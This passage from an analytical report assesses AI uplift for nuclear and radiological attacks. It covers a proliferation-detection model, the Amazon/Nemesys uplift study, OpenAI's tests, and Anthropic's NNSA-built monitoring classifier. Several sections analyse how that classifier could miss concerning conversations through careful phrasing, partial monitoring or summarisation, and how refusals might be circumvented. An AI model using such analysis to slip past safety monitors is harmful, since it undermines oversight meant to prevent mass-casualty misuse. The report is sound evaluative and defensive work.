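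The Limited AI scenario shows how the pieces fit together. *P* after *t* years is:

*P* = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−0.23*t*))

A second formula converts the index into the chance that an attempt goes undetected:

chance undetected = 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4 × index))

The 0.9 is there because Allison and Herzog assume that detectors have at least a 10% chance of success, however far behind they fall. (An earlier version of this formula in the paper has a sign reversed.) With the paper's numbers, the two formulas give the following path.

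| Year | *P* | *D* | Index | Chance undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 3% |
| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 29% |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 | 54% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 86% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 90% |

*P* overtakes *D* after about 6.3 years. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts per year worldwide, or one every twenty years. Multiplying that rate by the chance that an attempt goes undetected, and summing over the decade, gives 0.17 expected undetected attempts. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16%.

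They also test a "moonshot", in which governments invest early and *D* jumps by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. In another variation, which they call "opportunism", more states try for a weapon once *P* is far ahead, and the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold. The table gives their figures for the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

| Growth of *P* | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
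|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they think governments would do better to control the technology and reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

### Where the model's results come from

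Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast. None of its parameters comes from measuring AI on nuclear work. The slowest growth rate matches the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery. The middle one reflects Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. The fastest comes from a general estimate that some AI capabilities double every seven months. An AI system might become twice as good at programming in that time without making an enrichment plant any easier to hide.

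Most of the results depend on when *P* overtakes *D*. The chance of going undetected is close to zero until shortly before then and close to 90% soon after, so without opportunism the expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for each remaining year. In Limited AI, 3.7 years remain, which gives 0.17. In Transformative AI, *P* overtakes *D* after just over a year, which gives 0.40. The maximum over ten years is 0.45. The moonshot barely helps in Transformative AI because *P* still overtakes *D* in the second year and later upgrades never catch up.

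The ceiling of 120 is also decisive because it is higher than detection gets in any scenario, even with the moonshot, where *D* stops at 82. *P* must therefore overtake *D* eventually, however slowly AI improves. In Limited AI with the moonshot, this happens after about 10.3 years, just outside the ten-year period that Allison and Herzog report. Without further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.21 over fifteen years, compared with 0.003 over ten. Allison and Herzog tried ceilings from 100 to 140, all above 82. With a ceiling of 50, *P* would never overtake *D* and the risk would stay very small.

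The evidence for the starting level of detection is also thin. Allison and Herzog chose the slope of their detection curve to match the IAEA's goal of a roughly 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. That figure is a target rather than a measured success rate, and noticing that material is missing from a declared site is easier than finding a secret plant. Their formula also makes detection almost certain in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with inspectors largely missing Iraq's programme before 1991. However, the model could also understate detection, because each attempt faces detection only once, while a real programme can be discovered in any of the years it runs.

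Some of the paper's policy advice doesn't follow from its equations. Allison and Herzog say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the scenarios with the fastest AI growth. But in their formula, the risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, so it would fall from 0.90 to 0.85 of its maximum, a reduction of about 6%. Opportunism has a much larger effect, raising the chance of an undetected attempt in the Transformative AI scenario from 33% to 76%. Allison and Herzog say they based the parameters for opportunism "on plausibility rather than precedent".

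The model's most questionable assumption is that AI could make a secret weapons programme much easier to hide without giving any extra help to the analysts looking for it. In the Transformative AI scenario, hiding becomes several times easier within three years, but detection improves by exactly the same steps as in the Limited AI scenario. Some lag is reasonable to expect because governments are slow to adopt new tools, but it is odd to assume no extra improvement at all. The model does support the more modest conclusion that if hiding gets steadily easier and detection improves only after crises, an early detection upgrade is worth more than the same upgrade later.

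### How well can AI help detect a secret programme?

The IAEA collects far more information than its staff can easily examine. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. Camera footage may be the easiest material for AI to handle, because the camera doesn't move, a storage hall looks the same on most days, and the software only has to pick out moments for a person to watch. Allison and Herzog report that the agency is applying machine learning and digital twins (computer models that show how a facility should behave) to monitoring and inspections.

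They cite no figures for how often such systems miss a real diversion. A convincing figure would be hard to get even from a careful test, because known diversions are rare and a state planning one would try to make it look routine. Developers can stage examples, but these measure performance against the developers' own idea of how a state would cheat.

Analysts can use satellites to look for undeclared nuclear facilities. Commercial companies now provide detailed images every day, and thermal sensors can pick up heat from a reactor or an enrichment plant. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, about eight a day, which human analysts could review without much help. AI would be more useful for searching whole countries for sites nobody had thought to check. Allison and Herzog say that early work combining thermal images with AI shows promise, but that finding sites automatically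 remains difficult because states disguise them.

Detecting nuclear tests is probably the task best suited to machine learning. The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining data on ground vibrations, sound waves and traces of radioactive material. Earthquakes happen constantly, so there is plenty of data on innocent signals. But a test comes near the end of a weapons programme, when it is too late to prevent the state from getting the nuclear material.

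Trade data could give much earlier warning. Intelligence agencies already use software to look for suspicious purchases in customs, shipping and financial records. This is difficult because nearly all trade in industrial goods is legitimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 shipments in a million are for a secret programme, and that software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 shipments correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

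Combining sources helps a great deal. If a second, independent check on payments performed equally well on the flagged shipments, it would leave 81 illicit shipments and about 100 legitimate ones, few enough for investigators to work through. AI could be most valuable here, because it can compare records in many languages and formats that analysts would never have time to assemble. But the two checks have to be independent, and a competent front company will make its invoices match its customs forms, which AI could also help it do.

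Allison and Herzog warn that a promising algorithm may sit unused for years while the IAEA validates it and states object over sovereignty or commercial secrets. Some of that delay is reasonable. If the agency accuses a government of hiding nuclear material, it has to explain the evidence to other governments, and a score from a system nobody can interpret would persuade few of them.

Software cannot analyse information that inspectors were unable to collect. *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, wrote in September 2026 that the agency had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June. The agency had no current information about material that Iran had previously declared. Satellites could still photograph the buildings but could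 not show how much material was inside.

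## How much uplift has been measured?

Allison and Herzog had no measurements of how AI affects nuclear work to put into their model, and the experts at the Vienna workshops relied on their own judgement. An uplift study can replace some of that judgement with measurements. Some participants plan an attack with help from an AI model, others plan the same attack with only public tools, and experts compare the plans.

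Most studies of AI uplift are about biological weapons. The main exception is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Amazon, which develops the Nova models, and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots. Of the ten earlier studies it lists, nine were wholly or mainly about biology. The tenth, which Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts, mixed all four fields and found no significant uplift. Most of the experimental evidence on nuclear uplift therefore comes from the Amazon and Nemesys study.

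### How the study worked

Amazon and Nemesys invited more than 7,000 people, largely through universities and social media, and ended up with 527 usable participants. Each worked on one of the four fields. The organisers wanted people with a little technical education, because they thought a complete beginner could not act on a model's advice and an expert would not need it. Participants in the radiological field, for example, had taken at least one college-level course that covered radiation. The nuclear field had no minimum, since ordinary courses teach very little about smuggling, but to qualify, participants could not have completed more than two courses in nuclear science.

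Participants received a scenario with an attacker, a target, a budget and a goal. In the nuclear scenario, the attacker was a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and a $75,000 budget who wanted to acquire enough material for one weapon and take it to another country. In the other three scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to harm at least 100 people.

A control group planned for six hours with an internet search engine and no model. Another group had the model from the start. A crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then returned for four hours to revise the same plans with it. This let the study measure two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the gain from using a model to write a plan from scratch, estimated by comparing the group that had the model from the start with everyone who planned without it on the first day. Revisionist uplift is the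 gain from using a model to improve an existing plan, estimated by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with the originals.

Participants used the model heavily, with about 19 separate conversations per plan. The organisers hid the model's name and removed remarks that would reveal its use, so that the experts grading the plans would not know which ones it had helped with. This blinding was probably imperfect, since people who read a lot of AI-written text often recognise it.

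At least two technical and two operational experts graded every plan. Technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage from 0 to 10 and estimated the chance that the stage would work. Operational experts, many with careers in the military, intelligence or police, estimated the chances that security forces would stop the plot and that its non-scientific parts would succeed. Both panels also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

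The study counted uplift as material only if the improvement on at least one of these measures was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scale (one point out of ten, or ten percentage points). Statistically significant means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Both conditions had to hold for writing from scratch and for revising.

A rule this strict produces few false alarms but misses more real effects. That is sensible for most scientific claims but harder to justify in a safety test, where overlooking a dangerous ability can do far more harm than adding an unnecessary filter.

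### What the study found

Only radiological plans showed material uplift. People who wrote them with the model from the start scored significantly better on technical measures than people with only the internet. Nuclear and biological plans showed no material uplift. For chemical plans, the model improved the non-scientific parts of existing plans, but the improvement fell just short of material uplift.

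| Field | Planned with model from start / without model | Material uplift | Plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of success | Historical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 / 92 | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 49 / 90 | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 35 / 85 | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 46 / 89 | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The figures for expert-level instruction and estimated chance of success cover only plans that people wrote or revised with the model. Graders rated instruction "expert-level" if they thought the model's guidance was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD in the subject. They gave this rating to about 24 of the 91 nuclear plans (26%).

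The 26% figure does not measure uplift, because it involves no comparison with people who lacked the model. The chemical results show that such a figure can be high without uplift, since 69% of those plans had expert-level instruction and the study found no technical uplift. Nemesys still recommended finding out how the model had helped nuclear participants reach this level, which seems right, because a newer model could raise the 26% considerably.

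The estimated chance of success is the lower of the two panels' averages, and the study compared it with the historical record. Of 42 known radiological plots in which someone apparently intended to release material, three got as far as doing so, which gives a threshold of 7%. Of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material, the authorities recovered the material in 19, which leaves a possible success rate of 17%. (Thefts that nobody noticed are missing from that count, so the true rate may be higher.)

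These thresholds differ so much that we learn little about the model from its passing one. The chemical and nuclear plans failed with 11% and 8%, but both figures would have passed the radiological threshold. The radiological plans passed with 23%, which would have failed in chemistry or biology.

The study's measure of whether the model gave scientific or technical instruction is weaker still. A conversation counted if it contained at least one instructional word, such as "steps", and one scientific word, such as "gram", so a cake recipe could qualify. Between 96% and 98% of the plans involved such a conversation.

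Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model on examples aimed at the weakness and updating its content filters. It then repeated the test and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper doesn't give the scores or the number of participants for the repeat test. If that test was much smaller than the original study, the model could still have helped people without the effect being statistically significant.

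### What the nuclear scenario left out

Participants had to plan how to acquire nuclear material and smuggle it abroad. They did not have to get past the guards at a facility, sabotage a reactor or build a device. They also received the target in advance, although target selection is one of the two stages where the workshop experts expected AI to help most. The nuclear result is therefore evidence about smuggling, but only indirect evidence about theft from a guarded site and no evidence about sabotage.

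Nobody carried out the plans, and although the graders knew a lot about radiation, terrorism or organised crime, very few people anywhere have seen a nuclear smuggling operation succeed. A plan that reads well can still fail when the smuggler first meets a seller, who may be a fraud or a police officer. Participants had six hours, while a real smuggler might have months, so the graders had to guess what each plan would have looked like with more time. More time might help people without a model catch up, or it might let people with one learn to use it better.

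No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement from the original to the revised plans could have come from four extra hours and a second look. This flaw makes uplift easier to find, so the finding of no uplift in the nuclear plans is more convincing.

A different flaw might have hidden uplift. The paper says that people without the model "instead" had a search engine, which suggests that people with the model may not have had one. A real attacker could use both, which might work better than either alone.

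The paper does not name the model, but it was probably Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nemesys uplift study of that model with the same pattern of results. If it was the same study, the model was some way behind the frontier, at least in biology. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 24% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, o3-mini and later OpenAI models had already beaten the human experts' score of 38% by early 2025. The two companies may have graded the answers differently, and a biology score may not reflect how well a model can help with smuggling. But a null result from this model is weak evidence about the stronger models that other developers had released by the time the paper came out.

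Amazon also tested its own product, and its staff co-wrote the paper and had a say in the criteria, such as the 10% rule. The company deserves some credit for publishing an unwelcome radiological result. The paper says the criteria came before the data, but that claim would be easier to trust if Amazon had registered the criteria publicly beforehand, as researchers usually do with medical trials.

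### How large an effect could the study have missed?

In the nuclear field, 46 people used the model from the start and 89 planned without it. People's scores vary a good deal whatever tools they use, and the standard deviation measures that spread. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce some gap between the two groups' averages. The typical size of that gap, as a fraction of a standard deviation, is:

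√(1/46 + 1/89) ≈ 0.18

A real difference has to be considerably larger than this for a study to find it reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the required difference is:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.18 ≈ 0.51

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A difference of half a standard deviation is fairly large. The average person with the model would do better than about 69% of the people without it.

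The study also corrected for making many comparisons, since a researcher who checks 20 measures at the 5% level will on average find one false positive. The correction divides the 5% among the measures. In the nuclear scenario, five measures at each of four stages would make 20 comparisons, before counting the estimates for the whole plan. With 20, the 1.96 rises to 3.02:

(3.02 + 0.84) × 0.18 ≈ 0.70

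Suppose accuracy scores had a standard deviation of two points. A real improvement of one point, the smallest the study would call material, would then be half a standard deviation. After the correction, the study would find it significant only about 39% of the time. The improvement would also have to appear in the revised plans, which makes the study more likely to miss it, although the model had several measures on which it could pass.

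Detecting effects half as large would take four times as many people. The nuclear field alone would need about 540, slightly more than the whole study had across all four fields.

The 10% rule creates a separate problem when success is already unlikely. Technical experts gave the nuclear plans that people wrote with the model an average 8% chance of success. For that to be an improvement of ten percentage points, the plans written without the model would have needed a −2% chance, so the nuclear plans could not have met the threshold however much the model helped. A doubling from 4% to 8% would be serious in practice but would still have fallen below the threshold. By contrast, if estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the study would almost certainly have detected a doubling from 20% to 40%.

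The nuclear result is still some evidence, because the scores for accuracy and completeness may have left more room for improvement. It makes a very large benefit from this model unlikely in this scenario but does not rule out a moderate one.

### Why might the radiological result be different?

The study was least able to detect an effect on radiological plans, because only 35 people wrote them with the model from the start, fewer than in any other field. It still found one, so the real effect may have been large. But small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only an unusually large difference is statistically significant.

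The radiological result may also be due to chance. If the correction was applied separately within each field, the chance of at least one significant result by luck across the four fields could have been as high as 19%. Requiring a 10% improvement would lower that figure, as would requiring uplift in both writing and revising. But the paper's written results mention an improvement only in radiological plans that people wrote from scratch. Technical experts gave those plans a 28% chance of success on average, and gave the plans that people revised with the model only 17%, so it is unclear whether the radiological result met the study's own rule.

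The content of the tasks is a more persuasive explanation. The radiological scenario included technical work with radioactive material, and a model can explain much of the relevant physics from ordinary scientific literature. The nuclear scenario mostly involved finding a seller, avoiding the police and crossing a border. Public text contains little reliable information about these tasks, and better explanations do not make plutonium available to buy.

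The participants' backgrounds also differed. Radiological participants had studied radiation, while nuclear participants needed no background, so the radiological participants may have asked better questions and noticed more errors. Background cannot fully explain the difference in results, because chemical and biological participants had also taken relevant courses and showed no material uplift.

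The model may also have refused some requests more readily than others. Krishna and colleagues argue that the chemical, biological and nuclear results confirm that Amazon's existing safety systems are effective, which implies that those systems were running during the test. If so, the radiological result may reflect a gap in what Amazon had taught the model to refuse. The nuclear result would also be less reassuring, because it would partly measure refusals, which an attacker might find a way around. However, the model evidently answered many questions, since graders found expert-level instruction in every field.

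### Do the published figures agree?

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports 527 participants in its text, but the groups in its main table add up to 531, and the paper does not explain the difference. The difference is less than 1% of participants, too small to change the conclusions unless a result was right at the threshold.

The paper's expert counts also don't match, probably because some people were counted twice. It reports that 67 experts graded the plans, but lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which adds up to 78. The radiological and nuclear technical groups had 11 experts each and, according to the paper, were largely the same people. Counting the two groups as one gives 67.

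Krishna and colleagues' figure of "nearly 800 participants" is harder to match. It may include experts, facilitators or people whose plans were unusable, or the two documents may describe different studies.

More importantly, the sources disagree about the verdict. Krishna and colleagues say the model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold, while the July paper says radiological plans exceeded all of its criteria. An overall verdict makes little sense, since an attacker needs help in only one field. The July paper recommends evaluating each field independently.

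### What other developers have published

OpenAI has published scores on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for it. According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the first set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on topics relevant to proliferation. The second has 87 harder questions that require expert or tacit knowledge, including some on sabotage and illicit acquisition. Deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, got the highest scores, 77% on the first set and 74% on the second.

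These tests measure what a model knows, and nobody compared people with and without it. The card gives no human score for either test, although it does for several of its biology tests, so readers cannot tell whether a typical nuclear engineer would score above or below 74%. OpenAI describes GPT-4.5 as showing a 9% "uplift" over the older GPT-4o on the harder questions. The figure means that GPT-4.5 answered about eight more questions correctly, and does not measure what a person could achieve with the model's help.

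OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons. It also said that its tests were limited because they used no classified information, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration assesses Anthropic's models for proliferation risk, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. Government testers can design better tests, but they have good reasons not to publish the results.

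Other developers have tested less. According to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, citing the strength of existing measures against proliferation. This argument is reasonable for plutonium, which states guard closely, but much weaker for the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories. The only material uplift that Amazon and Nemesys found was radiological.

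A company can also publish a CBRN result without having tested anything nuclear. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, judged an earlier Amazon model safe to release after a CBRN assessment. Nemesys asked that model 120 questions, all about biology, and the automated tests covered only biology and chemistry. Biology gets most of the attention partly because developers think attackers face the fewest obstacles there, which is the reason OpenAI gives for concentrating on biological and chemical threats. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means that a result "below the CBRN threshold" may provide no evidence about nuclear risk.

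### What could real cases show?

Evidence that someone had used AI in a real nuclear plot would avoid many of the problems with experiments, but a single case would not measure uplift either. In January 2025 a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers repeated information already available online. Investigators could establish that he consulted a model but not what he would have done without it, and they would face the same difficulty with a nuclear plot.

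A rise in the number of plots would be better evidence, but it would take a long time to notice because there are so few. If the authorities discovered an average of 1.5 radiological plots a year (an invented figure) and AI doubled that rate, investigators would need more than five years of records for an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from ordinary variation. If AI raised the rate by half, they would need about 19 years. Nuclear plots are rarer still, so experiments will probably have to provide most of the evidence for a long time.

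## What can AI developers do, and how well does it work?

For most kinds of misuse, an AI developer can test its own models by hiring experts, such as virologists or hackers, to write questions and then checking the models' answers. This is much harder for nuclear weapons, because most of the people who know the right answers work for governments and would commit a crime by sharing them.

### Testing for knowledge the tester may not have

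The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified. Unlike most government secrets, which become secret when an official classifies them, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Someone who works out how to design a weapon from public physics may therefore have produced Restricted Data without seeing any classified documents. Passing it on can lead to prison, potentially for life if the person meant to harm the United States.

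It is unclear how far the courts would enforce this against a private citizen. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though its author had used no classified documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the principle. An AI model also combines public sources, and a developer that published everything its model had worked out about weapons could face a similar order.

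The law limits how well developers can test their own models. Their staff can't write or mark an exam whose answers are secret. If a model gives a plausible answer about weapons physics, they can't tell whether it is correct, and an official who told them would be confirming a secret. Even by asking a company to block one obscure technical question, the government would reveal that the question matters.

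### Anthropic's work with the NNSA

Anthropic's solution was to let people with security clearances test the model. In April 2024, experts at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to get dangerous help from it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too.

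Anthropic did not disclose the findings. In its 2025 system cards (the reports developers publish with new models), the company said that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and that the NNSA gave it only high-level results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers found anything alarming.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Because the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, it presumably leaves out the most sensitive distinctions, so the classifier is probably better at recognising a conversation's topic than at judging how dangerous its details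 are.

Testing the classifier was also difficult because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

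In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier was monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt it. Sharing the approach may be the most useful part of the project, because a list of indicators that one company is allowed to read could also help its competitors, while a year of top secret testing is much harder to repeat for every developer.

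The arrangement depends on Anthropic having good relations with the US government, and these soon broke down. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

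By September, the government was treating Anthropic inconsistently. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary suggested Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated supply chain risk. Later that month, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether the NNSA continued testing Claude during the dispute. Although the dispute was unrelated to nuclear misuse, a company that relies on one agency for its nuclear testing has no alternative if that agency stops.

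### What the test results imply

In the synthetic test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*.

Anthropic does not give the number of benign prompts, but its percentages allow a rough inference. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If it missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses were 3.8% of all prompts, the harmful share was:

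3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73

Of roughly 300 prompts, about 220 were therefore harmful and 80 benign. Eighty benign prompts is a small sample for estimating a low error rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would still have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.99^80), and one that wrongly flagged 4% would have about a 4% chance. The true false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from practically zero to close to 4%.

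The detection rate is based on a larger sample. The classifier missed about 12 of roughly 220 harmful prompts, so the true miss rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 3% and 9%. It is harder to know how well the synthetic prompts represent real misuse. The NNSA's knowledge shaped both the classifier and the prompts, so the test mostly shows that the classifier learned what the NNSA had described. Anthropic also refined the classifier after seeing earlier results and does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If they did not, the figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy slightly.

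Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know about the classifier, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged these prompts. This was a useful check, but Anthropic does not say how many such prompts there were or how many the classifier missed. Professional testers trying to provoke a model may also write more obviously alarming prompts than a cautious criminal would.

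### How many flags would be right?

Almost nobody who uses a chatbot is trying to build a nuclear weapon, so false flags can far outnumber correct ones, as in the search for illicit shipments. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning. In 10 million conversations, 100 would be concerning, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the benign conversations, it would produce about 100,000 false flags:

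95 ÷ (95 + 100,000) ≈ 0.001

Only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct. Both rates are assumptions, since Anthropic has published neither, and this estimate depends heavily on the second.

| Benign conversations flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 95 | 400,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 1% | 95 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

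Anthropic ran about 80 benign conversations through the classifier. It would need to run about 300,000 with no errors to be reasonably confident that the false-positive rate was below 0.001%.

However, this calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it treats every conversation as equally likely to cause a false alarm. The classifier is very unlikely to flag a request for a cake recipe, but its benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear topics, where mistakes are much more likely. Suppose that only 1 conversation in 1,000 is about nuclear topics, and that all false alarms come from those. A 1% false-positive rate among them would then produce about 99 false flags in 10 million conversations, and nearly half of all flags would be correct. At a 4% rate, about one in five would be correct. The false-positive rate among nuclear conversations therefore matters less than whether the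 classifier reliably ignores everything else, which Anthropic's published test apparently did not measure.

Soon after the classifier entered real use, events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, and it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic found the mistake through hierarchical summarisation, in which an AI system reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about enriched uranium may look suspicious alone but ordinary among many others about the same news story.

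These errors cause more trouble than the same number spread evenly over time because they come in bursts. During a nuclear crisis, millions of people would ask about nuclear weapons at once, so reviewers would face the most false flags when a real attempt might be most likely. Summarisation reduces the workload, but it could also clear a real attempt that resembles the innocent conversations around it. Anthropic reports that this step correctly cleared the news discussions, but not how often it clears conversations that it shouldn't.

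The harm caused by a false flag depends on what the developer does with it. If the flag only sends a conversation to a second automated check, it does very little harm. If it blocks the answer, a nuclear engineering student may be unable to finish an assignment and will probably switch to another model. If it leads to human review, someone at the company reads a private conversation. A developer can therefore accept many more false flags at the first stage than at the last, provided it keeps the stages separate.

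Partial monitoring also limits detection. If the classifier saw a random 20% of conversations (another invented figure), the chance of catching a single concerning one would be 0.2 × 0.948, or about 19%. Someone who had ten such conversations would have an 88% chance of being caught at least once, if each was equally likely to trigger a flag. But someone whose careful phrasing avoids a flag once will probably avoid it again, so the real figure would be lower.

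### Does a model without secrets need a classifier?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. By this reasoning, a test in which such a model reveals no secrets also proves very little.

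Anthropic partly addresses this objection in its explanation of the project. It argues that the same physics underlies both reactors and weapons, and that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge. On this view, a developer should build the monitoring before it knows that a model needs it.

Khlaaf is right that a classifier can't protect secrets that Claude doesn't have. But Livermore's three young physicists produced their design on paper without secret documents, and a model that reasons well might also make progress without them. Testing a model that has no access to secrets can show how far public information and reasoning will take someone, but only people who know the secrets can judge the results. A reassuring result applies only to the model that the NNSA tested, so the test would have to be repeated for its successors.

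Her objection is stronger as a criticism of the public evidence. Anthropic has not published anything showing that Claude could help with a nuclear weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier prevents a real harm or a hypothetical one, and secrecy makes this hard to resolve. The announcement also works as advertising, since it implies that Claude might be able to help build a bomb without the classifier.

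The classifier might be useful even if Claude's answers were worthless, because it could identify someone who was trying to build a weapon and might be getting better help elsewhere. But most people who ask about building weapons are probably curious, writing a novel or testing the model, and developers can't tell from a flag which users would ever act.

The classifier may also be designed to detect the wrong conversations. The NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, but the experts at the Vienna workshops thought AI would help most with choosing a target and planning an attack on it. Someone could ask Claude to compare public documents about several nuclear sites without ever mentioning a weapon, and Anthropic's published results do not show whether the classifier would flag that conversation. A filter for attack planning would also be harder to build, because journalists, local residents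 and the operators' staff read the same documents for good reasons.

### How developers' frameworks treat nuclear risk

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger model safeguards. The frameworks differ on whether nuclear and radiological risks need their own tests.

The 2025 versions of Amazon's, Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's safety frameworks each treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one group. Amazon's threshold is expert-level instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Having a radiological category at least gave the company a reason to test for a weakness it later tried to fix.

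OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also covered all four fields. The April 2025 version kept biological and chemical risks among the categories that can delay a release, but moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of "research categories" that OpenAI studies without attaching the same conditions. Meta's February 2025 framework has thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for nuclear or radiological weapons. According to its Grok 4 model card, xAI relies on the world's existing protection of nuclear material.

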